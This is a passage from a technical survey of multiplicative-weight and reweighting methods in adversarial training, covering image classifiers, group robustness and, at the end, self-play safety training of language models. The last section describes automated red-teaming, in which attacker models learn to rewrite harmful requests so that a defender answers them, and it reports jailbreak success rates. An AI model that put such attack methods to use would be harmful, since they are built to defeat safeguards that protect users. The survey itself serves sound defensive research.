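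The other option is to change the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, 2021) attributes the failure of importance weighting to losses with exponential tails, not to overparameterisation (having enough parameters to fit all the training data), and proposes a loss that falls as a power of the score. If the loss is 1/score for large scores, an example's weight is proportional to cᵢ/score². Multiplying cᵢ by 256 then changes the weight as much as dividing the score by 16, however large the score is.

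In the two-example data, gradient descent on this loss sends v towards the direction (1, 1.26) with equal multipliers and (1, 0.20) with multipliers in the ratio 256:1. Neither is the maximum-margin direction, so making the multipliers last reduces the margin. In Wang's experiments, the reweighted power loss had up to 9% better test accuracy than reweighted cross-entropy. The exponential-tail explanation applies to classification but doesn't account for the regression results of Zhai and colleagues, where the weights have no lasting effect even though squared loss has no exponential tail.

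### Importance sampling recommends different weights

Another way to justify adversarial training is to view it as importance sampling, which estimates an average over one distribution using samples from another. The goal is to make the training loss a precise estimate of how good an AI system is, so that gradient steps improve the system. Very bad actions may be rare, but they matter so much that they account for most of the variance in the system's overall value. The trainer should therefore oversample the situations where they might happen.

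For a fixed number of samples, the estimate is most precise if each kind of situation gets samples in proportion to its frequency times the standard deviation of its outcomes. Hedge starts with equal weights and updates them using only the scores. The next table uses invented numbers and has one Hedge option for each kind of situation.

| Situation | Frequency | Standard deviation of outcomes | Current score | Importance-sampling share | Hedge share |
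|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 99.7% | 1 | 3 | 33% | 2% |
| Possible catastrophe | 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 33% | 12% |
| Chance to prevent a catastrophe | 0.1% | 1,000 | 3 | 33% | 2% |
| Harmless task that always fails | 0.1% | 0 | −1 | 0% | 85% |

The two methods disagree most about the last two rows. A system might be able to report a security flaw that another AI system could exploit, which would do almost as much good as a catastrophe would do harm. Hedge gives such cases little weight if the system already scores well on them. Importance sampling oversamples them, because extremely good outcomes add variance too. The case for oversampling only bad outcomes therefore depends on the worst outcomes being further from typical than the best ones. A task that always fails in the same harmless way adds nothing to the uncertainty, so importance sampling ignores it, while Hedge gives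 it most of the weight.

The methods also have different objectives. Importance sampling divides each sampled loss by the factor by which the trainer oversampled that example, so the average loss stays the same and only the noise falls. Hedge doesn't make this correction because it is meant to replace the average with something close to the worst case. Importance sampling therefore better suits a trainer who knows the frequencies and stakes and wants good average performance, while Hedge better suits one who must guarantee a minimum score on every example.

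### Mislabelled examples

A high example weight doesn't mean that a case is common or that a mistake on it is harmful. A case's frequency affects only its starting weight, through the number of copies in the training set. A trivial mistake and a dangerous one get the same weight if their scores are equal. Multiplying the loss on dangerous cases by 1,000 only deducts 6.9 from their scores.

The weights also aren't evidence that a label is correct. Suppose a classifier has learned the true pattern and gives 999 correctly labelled examples a score of 3, while one mislabelled example gets −3. The mislabelled example's exponential weight is e⁶ ≈ 403 times that of each other example, or 29% of the total. If the scores are 5 and −5, its share is 96%. The logistic loss reduces these shares to 2% and 13%. But a correctly labelled example of a rare kind can have the same low score, and therefore the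 same weight, so a high weight is a good reason to check a label but doesn't show that the label is wrong.

If the model has enough parameters to fit the wrong label, the example's score eventually becomes positive and its weight falls. The example can still become a support vector and move the final boundary. In one of Byrd and Lipton's tests, 5% of the cat and dog images had flipped labels. The network could still fit the training set, and class weights again had little effect on the final predictions.

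In that regime, giving a suspect example a small fixed weight only delays its influence. With the exponential loss, a multiplier of 0.01 has the same effect as adding 4.6 to the example's score, which becomes negligible as scores grow. To keep a wrong label from affecting the final classifier, the trainer has to correct it, delete the example, or stop the model from fitting it.

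## Methods that set weights by an explicit multiplicative update

In the linear equivalence, the example weights appear inside the gradient and are not stored. A trainer can instead keep the weights as a separate variable and update them by Hedge's rule. It can assign weights to whatever it wants to protect, such as single examples, classes or subgroups of the data, or to types of attack. This works with any model and any loss, but the guarantees are weaker than for linear models because the learner is usually a neural network that takes gradient steps instead of finding a best response.

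### One update by hand

Suppose a classifier's accuracies on three classes under attack are 60%, 45% and 20%. The player that sets the weights seeks to increase the weighted error, so it multiplies each class's weight by exp(η × error) and rescales. With equal starting weights and η = 1, the first update is as follows.

| Class | Robust accuracy | Error | Multiplier | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
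| A | 60% | 0.40 | 1.49 | 0.27 |
| B | 45% | 0.55 | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| C | 20% | 0.80 | 2.23 | 0.41 |

The trainer now multiplies each class's average loss by its new weight and trains for another epoch. Suppose this changes the accuracies to 54%, 40% and 29%. The worst class has gained 9 points, and the average has fallen from 41.7% to 41.0%. The total errors are now 0.86, 1.15 and 1.51, so the next weights are 0.24, 0.31 and 0.45. Class C gains weight again despite improving, because it still has the largest error.

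The weights stop moving only when all the classes that still have weight have the same error. If class C's error stayed 10 percentage points above class B's whatever the trainer did, the ratio of C's weight to B's would grow by a factor of e every ten rounds, until C had nearly all the weight. A smaller η would only delay this.

By contrast, if a rule uses only current errors and sets weights proportional to exp(error/r), constant errors give constant weights, and r sets a lasting compromise between average and worst-case error. Some of the methods below use running totals of the errors, as Hedge does, and others use only the current model's errors.

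### Single examples: minimising the largest loss

In *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) put weights on individual training examples, without perturbations, to find a model whose largest loss on any training example is small. *Thinking Inside the Ball* (2021) notes that, for linear losses, this is the same problem as training a hard-margin support vector machine.

Hedge would need all m losses in every round. Their algorithm, Focused Online Learning, needs only one:

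1. Draw an example, half the time uniformly and half the time according to the current shares q. Example i then has probability pᵢ = ½qᵢ + 1/(2m).
2. Pass the example to an online learner, such as the perceptron, which updates the model.
3. Multiply the example's weight by exp(ηℓ/pᵢ), where ℓ is the loss it had before the update. Leave all other weights alone.

The algorithm draws example i with probability pᵢ, and dividing by pᵢ corrects for this sampling, so the log of the example's weight rises by ηℓ per round on average, as it would under Hedge. The uniform draws keep every pᵢ at or above 1/(2m), so with the prescribed step of η = 1/(2m) no update multiplies a weight by more than e. Storing the weights in a tree keeps the time for sampling and updating to order log m per round.

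The theorem assumes the learner has a mistake bound C, meaning its total loss is at most C on every sequence of training examples. For the perceptron on separable data, C is Novikoff's bound, 1/γ². For a tolerance κ, the algorithm runs for at least 8C/κ rounds and at least order (m log m)/κ rounds, then picks order (log m)/κ of its past models at random. With high probability, the average loss of these models is at most κ on each training example.

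If the loss is the classification error and κ = 0.49, more than half of the chosen models are right on each training example, so their majority vote makes no mistakes on the training set. This takes about m + C perceptron steps, up to logarithmic factors. According to Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler, stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of mC steps to reach the same point. With 50,000 examples and C = 10,000, m + C is 60,000 and mC is 500 million.

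The theorem also applies to adversarially perturbed data, since ℓ can be any loss between 0 and 1, including the error under the worst perturbation. The adversarial perceptron of Charles and colleagues provides the mistake bound for linear classifiers under a Euclidean attack, but neural networks have no such bound. In the linear case, the majority vote therefore classifies every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation.

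Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler argue for minimising the largest loss because rare cases may matter. In one of their constructed distributions, nearly all signed examples are (a, 1) and a small fraction are (a, −2a), where a is a small positive number. A classifier that points along the typical example gets every rare one wrong, yet its average error is tiny. If the training set contains even one rare example, a classifier with no training errors is right on the whole distribution. But they warn that a single outlier can make the minimiser of the largest loss meaningless, and they propose variants that tolerate some outliers.

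### Heuristic weights and stronger attacks

Researchers introduced example weights into the adversarial training of networks in a less formal way. Fakorede, Nirala and colleagues (2023), in *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training*, compare two earlier weighting schemes with their own. All three give more weight to examples near the decision boundary, but they measure nearness differently.

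GAIRAT, a geometry-aware method from 2020, counts the number k of PGD steps that the attack needs before the model misclassifies the example. With its standard settings and a ten-step attack, the published formula simplifies to

weight = 1/(1 + exp(2k − 8)).

This is the logistic weight of an example with score 2k − 8. It is nearly 1 for an example that the model already gets wrong, 0.5 at four steps and 0.000006 at ten. Examples that withstand the attack until the last step therefore contribute almost nothing to training.

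MAIL, from 2021, also uses a logistic formula. Its score is the probability of the correct label on the perturbed input minus the probability of the most likely wrong label. Unlike a count of attack steps, this score is continuous and doesn't depend on the path of the attack.

The method of Fakorede and colleagues, VIR, uses

weight = a · exp(−g × (probability of the correct label on the clean input)) · D + b,

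where D is the KL divergence between the model's predictions on the clean and perturbed inputs, and a, g and b are constants. The constant b is a floor that keeps easy examples in training. With their settings for ordinary adversarial training (a = 7, g = 10, b = 0.007) and D = 1, an example with a clean probability of 0.5 has about 7 times the weight of one with 0.9. Without the floor, it would have 55 times the weight.

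None of the three schemes has a regret guarantee, so the evidence for them is experimental. The table shows results for ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 with a max-norm budget of about 8/255. AutoAttack combines four attacks, one of which uses no gradients. TRADES, a 2019 variant of adversarial training, minimizes the loss on clean inputs plus a penalty for differences between the predictions on clean and perturbed inputs.

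| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 84.1% | 51.6% | 47.9% |
| with GAIRAT weights | 83.3% | 54.9% | 32.9% |
| with MAIL weights | 84.3% | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| with VIR weights | 84.6% | 56.4% | 48.2% |
| TRADES | 83.6% | 52.1% | 48.3% |
| with VIR weights | 82.0% | 54.9% | 51.0% |

GAIRAT scores 3 points higher than plain adversarial training under PGD but 15 points lower under AutoAttack. On a larger network, it kept 57.1% accuracy under PGD but only 52.0% under Square, an attack that queries the model without seeing its gradients. An attack with less information should do less damage, so the likely explanation is that training has made the gradients misleading, as Fakorede and colleagues suggest. They also blame the low weights that GAIRAT gives to easy examples, which fits the formula above.

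VIR avoids this collapse, but its gain over plain adversarial training shrinks from 4.8 points under PGD to 0.3 under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100 and on photographs of house numbers, VIR weights change AutoAttack results by less than 0.1 points.

The 2.7-point gain over TRADES is larger, but the two methods differ in more than the distribution of weights. The TRADES baseline multiplies its penalty by 4. The VIR version multiplies it by 5 and, from epoch 76, when reweighting begins, also by a weight of at least 1.6. Every example's penalty is then at least twice as strong as in the baseline. This extra strength alone could account for some of the gain and for the loss of 1.5 points of clean accuracy.

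### Example weights from a KL penalty

Sow, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Doubly Robust Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, object that such schemes have no principled basis and derive the weights from an optimisation problem instead. It is the earlier soft-maximum problem with the KL penalty multiplied by r, so the weights are

wᵢ ∝ exp(ℓᵢ/r),

where ℓᵢ is the current loss of example i on its perturbed input. A large r brings back the plain average. As r approaches zero, all the weight goes to the example with the highest loss, which they say makes training unstable. These weights depend only on the current model, so they are a damped best response, not Hedge's running total.

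The weights are scaled by a sum over all examples, which can't be computed from a single minibatch, so the DONE algorithm keeps a running average of exp(ℓ/r) over recent batches. The worst perturbation also might not change smoothly with the model's parameters. Adding a penalty near the edge of the perturbation budget makes it do so, which lets the trainer's gradient include how the attacker will react to a change in the model.

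If smoothness conditions hold and each example has a unique best perturbation, the average squared gradient of the objective after T steps falls as 1/√T, up to an error that shrinks exponentially with the number of attack steps. Training therefore approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, but the largest loss there may still be large. The rate also requires a batch size that grows in proportion to T.

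On CIFAR-10, one version of DONE raised average accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.3% to 57.7%, and accuracy on the three weakest classes from 28.4% to 40.1%. Under AutoAttack, average accuracy rose only from 45.2% to 45.6%, and two other versions did about 1 point worse than plain adversarial training. The weakest-class figures are only for PGD, so they are weak evidence of a real worst-case gain. The results on house numbers are stronger, with a gain of up to 2.9 points under AutoAttack. GAIRAT and MAIL again did worse than plain adversarial training under AutoAttack on both data sets, which independently supports the finding of Fakorede and colleagues.

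### Classes

A class contains many examples, so a wrong label cannot dominate its weight as easily. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, run Hedge over the K classes plus one further option, the average over all the data. After each epoch they measure the loss Lₖ of every option under attack on a validation set, and set

wₖ ∝ exp(η × total validation loss of option k so far).

The next epoch trains on the weighted sum of the options' losses. When the classes are of equal size, the extra option doesn't change the worst case, because an average never exceeds its largest term.

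For losses between 0 and 1, their theorem states that

max over k of [ min over t of Lₖ(model t) ] ≤ (average weighted loss over T epochs) + ln(K + 1)/(ηT).

It also assumes that each class's average loss over the epochs is somewhat higher than its lowest loss. The left-hand side can be lower than the worst-class loss of every model, because each class's lowest loss may come from a different epoch. If two classes have losses of 0.1 and 0.9 after one epoch and 0.9 and 0.1 after the next, the left-hand side is 0.1, but both models have a worst-class loss of 0.9.

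An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound. For every class, the average loss of all T models is at most the right-hand side divided by 1 − η. This limits the loss of a random mixture of the models, as in the general regret theorem, without the extra assumption. However, with ten classes, η = 0.1 and 100 epochs, the last term is still 0.24. The average weighted loss is also not guaranteed to be small, since the network takes gradient steps on a non-convex loss. And WAT outputs a single model, chosen on the validation set, rather than the mixture.

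The experiments are more encouraging. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, TRADES had an average accuracy of 48.6% under AutoAttack, but only 21.7% on its worst class. WAT raised the worst class to 30.1% and lowered the average to 46.0%. On a larger network, it raised the worst class from 20.9% to 30.7% and lowered the average from 51.2% to 49.1%. These figures come from AutoAttack, so they are better evidence than gains under PGD alone.

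Cost-sensitive learning came closest to WAT on the worst class, with 29.2% on ResNet-18. It trailed by 0.9 points, or nine of the 1,000 test images in a class. But its average accuracy was only 40.3%, so WAT reached about the same worst-class accuracy while giving up much less average accuracy. On CIFAR-100, TRADES classified 1% of its worst class correctly. WAT's advantage over the best alternative was as small as 1 point, which is one of the 100 test images in each class.

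### Types of attack

A network trained against one attack is often weak against others. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, consider attacks on an image's pixels and on its discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes the image as a sum of waves. A small change to the waves can change some pixels a lot and still be hard to see. On CIFAR-10, a network trained against max-norm pixel attacks had 44.0% accuracy under those attacks but 27.3% under DCT attacks. A network trained against DCT attacks had 51.9% accuracy under DCT attacks but 11.8% under pixel attacks.

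They therefore run Hedge over six types of attack, one for each combination of the three norms (ℓ1, ℓ2 and max norm) and two descriptions. This is the earlier scheme in which the attacker runs Hedge and the learner best-responds, except that the attacker's options are these six types instead of a list of perturbations. After each round, the trainer multiplies the weight of type i by exp(ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is the new network's average loss under that type.

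With k types and losses between 0 and 1, after on the order of (ln k)/κ² rounds the mixture's worst-case loss is at most κ above the best single network's, plus any loss added by imperfect training. If the loss is convex in the network's output, as cross-entropy is, the same guarantee holds when the networks' outputs are averaged.

The practical version takes several shortcuts. It draws one type of attack for each minibatch, with probabilities equal to the weights, so the computation per minibatch hardly depends on the number of types. It updates the weights on a validation set every five epochs, and outputs the average *parameters* of the last three saved networks. A run of 200 epochs therefore has only 40 updates. Even if every training step were a perfect best response, Hedge's bound on the average regret after 40 updates would be 0.15.

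Awasthi and colleagues compare this with two simpler rules. The greedy rule always trains on the type with the highest current loss, and round robin takes the types in turn. The table shows accuracies for ResNet-50, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10. The first row gives the mean and standard deviation over runs, and the third row gives the average of the published accuracies for the six types.

| Measure | Greedy | Round robin | Hedge, last network | Hedge, last three averaged |
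|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst type of attack | 34.6 ± 5.6% | 30.0 ± 1.5% | 35.7 ± 6.4% | 39.1 ± 1.7% |
| Worst type for each image | 32.0% | 29.7% | 33.2% | 36.2% |
| Average over the six types | 50.4% | 52.4% | 49.7% | 52.3% |
| Clean images | 78.6% | 81.8% | 79.6% | 80.7% |

The comparison with the greedy rule isn't quite fair, because three networks were averaged for Hedge but not for the greedy rule. Most of Hedge's advantage appears after this averaging. Its last network alone beats the greedy one by only 1.1 points, far less than the variation between runs. So it is unclear how much the multiplicative update itself contributes on CIFAR-10.

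The results are clearer on MNIST, where Hedge's last network had 57.6% accuracy under the worst type of attack, compared with 22.1% for greedy and 9.8% for round robin. Like follow-the-leader, the greedy rule puts all its weight on one option. Awasthi and colleagues argue that it is unstable because it neglects the second-worst attack, which may be almost as harmful as the worst.

The second row of the table shows a limit of weighting whole types of attack. The theorem covers an attacker who uses one type on every image. An attacker who tries all six types on each image does more damage, and lowered Hedge's accuracy on MNIST from 57.6% to about 36%. To protect against that attacker, the loss must use the worst type for each image, which requires computing six attacks per image. Hedge over types took much less computation. Training on CIFAR-10 took 9.5 hours, compared with 7.7 for a single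 type of pixel attack.

### Groups of data

Group DRO (Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) applies the same rule to subgroups of the training data, usually without perturbations. It multiplies each group's weight by exp(η × the group's loss) and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. In *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024) argue that loss can be the wrong measure of which group the model should improve on, because some groups have noisier labels than others and no model can remove that noise.

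A simple case adapted from their synthetic experiment shows the problem. Suppose the correct prediction is x² in group A and x² + 1 in group B, and the model can't see the group. The labels have a noise variance of 1.5 in A and 0.05 in B. If the model predicts x² + c, the expected squared losses are

A: c² + 1.5, and B: (1 − c)² + 0.05.

At c = 0, the losses are 1.5 for Group A and 1.05 for Group B. Any change in c increases A's loss, which is the larger one, so Group DRO settles at c = 0. The model is then exactly right for A and off by 1 for B, whereas at c = ½ it would be off by only ½ for both. Group DRO doesn't settle at c = ½ because it counts the noise in A as model error.

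One remedy is to use each group's excess loss, which is its loss minus the loss of the best model for that group alone. At c = 0, the excess loss is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the weights move towards B. The literature calls this excess "regret", but it differs from an online player's regret. Agarwal and Zhang proposed this method, minimax regret optimisation (MRO), in 2022. It requires first training a separate model for every group.

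Hastings and colleagues avoid those extra models by adding an adversary that looks for predictable errors. Write h(x) for the model's prediction, y for the label and h₀(x) for the average label at x. The adversary chooses a function f to maximise the average of

2(y − h(x)) f(x) − f(x)².

Averaging over the noise replaces y with h₀(x). The expression is then largest when f(x) = h₀(x) − h(x), where it equals (h₀(x) − h(x))². This maximum is the squared distance from the correct prediction and doesn't include the noise. The trainer updates the group weights multiplicatively, using this value instead of the loss. For linear models with M groups, the result after T rounds is within order √((ln M)/T) of the optimum. The method is a heuristic for neural networks.

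The method was tested on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. The model must tell blond from dark hair, and the four groups are the combinations of hair colour and gender. In a noisy version, half of the images in the two dark-haired groups were randomly labelled blond or dark with equal probability. The table shows how far accuracy on the worst group fell below that of a model trained for that group.

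| Method | Shortfall, clean labels | Shortfall, noisy labels | Average accuracy, clean | Average accuracy, noisy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 10.0 points | 28.9 points | 92.4% | 73.2% | 4.8 hours |
| MRO | 10.0 points | 10.0 points | 92.5% | 73.9% | 12.5 hours |
| Moment-based method | 13.3 points | 10.0 points | 89.3% | 71.3% | 7.5 hours |

With noisy labels, Group DRO neglected blond men, whose labels were clean, but both remedies prevented this. The moment-based method was faster than MRO but had lower average accuracy in both tests, and with clean labels it was worse than plain Group DRO on both measures. MRO therefore looks better when there are few groups, and the moment-based method looks better when training a separate model for each group would be too slow.

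The same problem can affect weights over classes or examples under attack. A class may have a high robust loss because its images are ambiguous rather than because it had too little weight in training. WAT doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it would keep raising the weight of such a class.

### The price of a better worst case

Ordinary adversarial training minimises the average loss on the training set, so if it does this perfectly, no reweighting can lower that loss further. A method that appears to improve both the worst case and the average must therefore have helped in some other way, for example by improving generalisation to new images. It may also have made the test attack less effective, as happened with GAIRAT.

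The average accuracy a trainer has to give up depends on how far the weights move. Li and Liu repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with different Hedge steps and measured accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Step η | Worst class | Average |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no reweighting | 21.7% | 48.6% |
| 0.01 | 22.6% | 47.7% |
| 0.05 | 28.1% | 47.1% |
| 0.1 | 30.1% | 46.0% |
| 0.5 | 31.1% | 44.0% |

Raising the step η from 0.01 to 0.05 improves the worst class by 5.5 points and lowers the average by 0.6. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 improves the worst class by only 1.0 and lowers the average by 2.1. In the theory of long games, η affects how quickly the weights reach the hardest mixture, not which mixture that is. A network trains for a limited number of epochs, so in practice η also determines how much the average falls.

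Setting the weights by hand produced a similar pattern. Raising the weakest class's weight from 0.05 to 0.15 increased worst-class accuracy by 23.1% and reduced average accuracy by only 0.09%. Raising it further to 0.25 reduced both, probably because the other classes had lost too much weight. Unlike hand-set weights, an adaptive rule can move weight back when another class falls behind.

The trade-off between worst-case and average accuracy was even better across types of attack than across classes. Compared with round robin, Hedge with averaging gained 9.1 points under the worst type and lost only 0.1 on the average over all six. Round robin had spent equal effort on ℓ2 attacks, under which accuracy was already above 70%, so Hedge could shift effort away from them with little loss of accuracy. This is harder with classes, because training a network to recognise more cats under attack can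 directly make it misclassify dogs.

WAT protects better than TRADES against an attacker who can choose which class to attack, lowering the attack's success rate from 78% to 70%. But it is slightly worse when the attacker targets all classes equally often, with attacks succeeding on 54% of images instead of 51%.

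## Language models trained against a learned attacker

An attack on an image classifier changes pixel values within a budget, so PGD can follow a gradient towards a damaging perturbation. An attack on a language model is usually a piece of text, and a trainer can have a second language model write it. This attacker rewrites a harmful request to get the defender to answer it, and a judge model scores the exchange. The attacker and defender both learn by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Hedge's options would be all possible prompts for the attacker and all possible replies for the defender, which are too many to store a weight for each. But a penalty that keeps the models close to a reference model still makes their ideal updates multiplicative.

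### Games too large for a list of weights

Hazan (2023), in *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, discusses this obstacle in debate, a proposal in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. Every possible text is a legal move, so he puts the number of strategies at about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and rules out multiplicative weights. As with the pixel perturbations of a digit image, the algorithm would need a manageable number of rounds but too many weights.

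An AI system might instead find the best response to everything the opponent has played so far. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the talk, cites an earlier lower bound for this approach. No efficient algorithm that uses only such best responses can in general keep its regret below order √N, which here is 2⁵⁰⁰.

Hazan gets around the bound by using randomness. If the system plays follow-the-perturbed-leader, adding noise to each option's total payoff, its expected regret is of order √(T ln N). If it multiplies each total by η and then adds independent Gumbel noise, option i comes out highest with probability proportional to exp(η × its total payoff). One perturbed best response is therefore exactly a draw from Hedge's distribution, and the system doesn't have to store the weights.

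Chen and colleagues use Gumbel noise in an algorithm that also has low *internal* regret, which means that the player could not have gained much by replacing every use of one action with another. The algorithm averages many perturbed responses in each round, which protects it against opponents who adapt to its play. A single draw would be riskier, for the reason Pokutta and Xu give in their warning about sampled strategies. For 1,000 rounds and a 1% chance of failure, the algorithm needs about 11,500 responses per round.

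The analysis counts each response as one unit of time, however hard it is for the AI system to produce. Sampling randomly from a language model is not equivalent to adding noise to the total payoff of every possible text. Hazan himself called the algorithm "not yet practical".

Chen and colleagues tested the general idea in a small experiment, using GPT-3.5 for both debaters and the judge on 100 reading questions where only the debaters could see the passage. They added noise to the judge's scores, sampled the debaters' replies more randomly, or did both. All three versions led to more correct verdicts than the control, and the combination helped most (p = 0.045, one-tailed). This is weak evidence because the experiment compared three versions against one control. It also involved no training and didn't measure regret.

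### A KL penalty makes the update multiplicative

Write Q(x) for the probability that the attacker writes prompt x, Q₀(x) for the same probability under the reference model, and r(x) for the average reward that x earns against the current defender. The attacker maximises

Σₓ Q(x) r(x) − β Σₓ Q(x) ln(Q(x)/Q₀(x)).

This is the soft-maximum problem from the discussion of example weights, with the reference model in place of equal shares and a price of β on the KL divergence. Its solution has the same form:

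Q(x) ∝ Q₀(x) exp(r(x)/β).

The ideal attacker therefore multiplies each prompt's reference probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If β = 0.1, a prompt with reward 1 gains a factor of e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 over a prompt with reward 0.

Rescaling requires a sum over all possible prompts, but this sum cancels when we compare two of them:

β ln(Q(x)/Q₀(x)) − β ln(Q(x′)/Q₀(x′)) = r(x) − r(x′).

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this by adjusting the left-hand side to fit judgements about which of two outputs is better, so the trainer never computes the sum. The model's parameters then hold the weights implicitly, much as v does for a linear classifier.

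This optimum is not yet Hedge over many rounds, because r depends only on the current defender. It is a damped best response, like the example weights in the DONE algorithm. If the trainer instead penalises distance from the previous round's attacker, the update is

Qₜ₊₁(x) ∝ Qₜ(x) exp(η rₜ(x)).

After many rounds, each prompt's probability is proportional to its starting probability times exp(η × its total past reward), which is Hedge. Applying the same step to the penalised reward, r − β ln(Q/Q₀), gives

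Qₜ₊₁(x) ∝ Qₜ(x)^(1−ηβ) · Q₀(x)^(ηβ) · exp(η rₜ(x)).

Each round now multiplies the weight on old rewards by 1 − ηβ. If the defender stops changing, the attacker settles at the optimum above.

The defender's update has the same form. For each prompt, it multiplies the probability of every reply by exp(η × reward), so the defender ideally runs a separate copy of Hedge for each prompt. A neural network only approximates this because all prompts share its parameters, so a step that changes the probability of one reply also changes the probabilities of others.

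Self-play preference methods use these updates to train a model against itself. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) and *Self-Play Preference Optimization* (SPPO; Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) define a zero-sum game in which two replies to the same prompt compete for a judge's preference. The game allows for circular preferences, which a single score per reply cannot represent.

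SPPO multiplies each reply's probability by exp(η × its chance of beating a reply drawn from the current model). Suppose the model gives replies A and B equal probability and the judge prefers A to B 80% of the time. If a reply has a one-half chance of beating itself, A beats a random reply from the model 65% of the time and B 35% of the time. With η = 1, the odds of A rise by a factor of e^0.3 ≈ 1.35, and its probability becomes 57%. If every update is exact, the average of the models approaches the equilibrium at a rate of order 1/√T, by the same regret argument as for mixtures of classifiers.

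Nash learning's pull towards the reference model prevents the cycling that can occur when both players use plain Hedge, so with exact updates the latest model itself converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game. Both guarantees cover training as well as the equilibrium, but only for replies to given prompts, since neither game has a player who searches for prompts that cause failures.

### Four designs

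Four recent systems add a learned attacker. Each starts from a mix of harmful and harmless requests, because a defender trained only on harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026; first posted in June 2025) introduces Self-RedTeam, a system in which a single model plays both attacker and defender. In each role, the model reasons privately before writing its prompt or reply. The game is zero-sum except for rewards for following the format and for keeping the original request's intent.

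AdvGame, from December 2025, departs from this design by using separate attacker and defender models and a reward that is not zero-sum. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model that can write harmful attacks when asked is necessarily an unsafe defender. They reject the zero-sum reward because an attacker could win by making the defender produce gibberish. Their attacker earns a reward when the defender answers a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. The judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one separately. The outputs come from running averages of the two models' parameters, a practical substitute for the mixture with the reference model in Nash learning.

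*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, February 2026) keeps the safety rewards zero-sum but trains two separate models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. It uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several outputs for the same input and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Safety-trained models often refuse to write attacks, so the attacker first learns from worked examples of 20 rewriting strategies. Reinforcement learning then uses 15,000 harmful and 15,000 harmless requests.

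Microsoft's AdvGRPO, described in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, June 2026), also alternates between the attacker and the defender, training each for ten steps at a time. It starts with an attacker already trained against a fixed model, because an untrained one is so weak that the defender learns little from it. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for this kind of training, but all the Microsoft runs were stable.

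### What the theorems guarantee

Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, the defender is safe on every prompt. In their game, an unsafe reply gives the defender a payoff of −1, a refusal 0, and a safe reply at least 0. If some prompt gave the defender a negative average payoff, the attacker could use it every time, so the defender's equilibrium payoff would be negative. But the defender could then gain by refusing everything, which guarantees at least 0, and that contradicts the equilibrium.

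If the defender's replies are random, this argument covers only their average payoff. Suppose the attacker never uses a certain prompt, and the defender answers it with a helpful, safe reply (payoff 1) 60% of the time and an unsafe reply (payoff −1) 40% of the time, for an average payoff of 0.2. If the defender can do no better than refuse on another prompt, the attacker prefers that prompt and never exploits the unsafe replies. The two strategies can therefore form a Nash equilibrium.

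Wen and colleagues close this gap with a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must respond optimally to every prompt, including those the attacker never uses. If every prompt has a safe fallback, then every reply the defender might give is safe. The proof does not rely on the attacker, because optimal replies to all prompts already imply safety.

Paulus and colleagues show that their KL-penalised game has a unique equilibrium if the models can give every text its own probability. Here, too, the defender's best replies don't depend on how the attacker plays. The penalty makes unsafe replies unlikely but not impossible. If the reference model gives an unsafe reply 30% of the time, and the reward for that reply is 1 lower than for a safe one, then a penalty weight of β = 0.1 reduces its probability to about 0.002%.

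All three results concern an equilibrium, not the training procedure. Liu and colleagues state that their theorem does not guarantee convergence. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that computing their equilibrium exactly is generally intractable for language models, so their alternating updates only approximate it. Bullwinkel and colleagues report experiments but no theorem.

None of these theorems bounds regret, and the experiments instead measure how often attacks succeed. To measure the defender's regret, a trainer would need the best fixed defender against the whole sequence of attacks. The trainer could estimate regret by saving all the attacks and training a new model on them, but the estimate would probably be too low because the new model might not be the best possible.

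The attacker matters because real training covers only a tiny fraction of prompts, and the attacker determines which ones the defender learns from. In the idealised games, a defender that learned the best reply to every prompt would not need an attacker.

### Results against fixed and adaptive attacks

Three of the systems have reported results for the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on four public test sets before and after training. The AdvGRPO column is for the larger of two attackers, which has 14 billion parameters.

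| Test set | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 27.8 → 16.1 | 31.6 → 4.7 | 18.8 → 4.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 86.4 → 48.9 | 69.6 → 8.5 | 85.9 → 21.2 |
| DAN | 39.0 → 22.2 | 36.3 → 10.3 | 39.3 → 24.0 |
| WildGuardTest | 30.3 → 17.9 | 38.6 → 1.2 | 23.7 → 1.7 |

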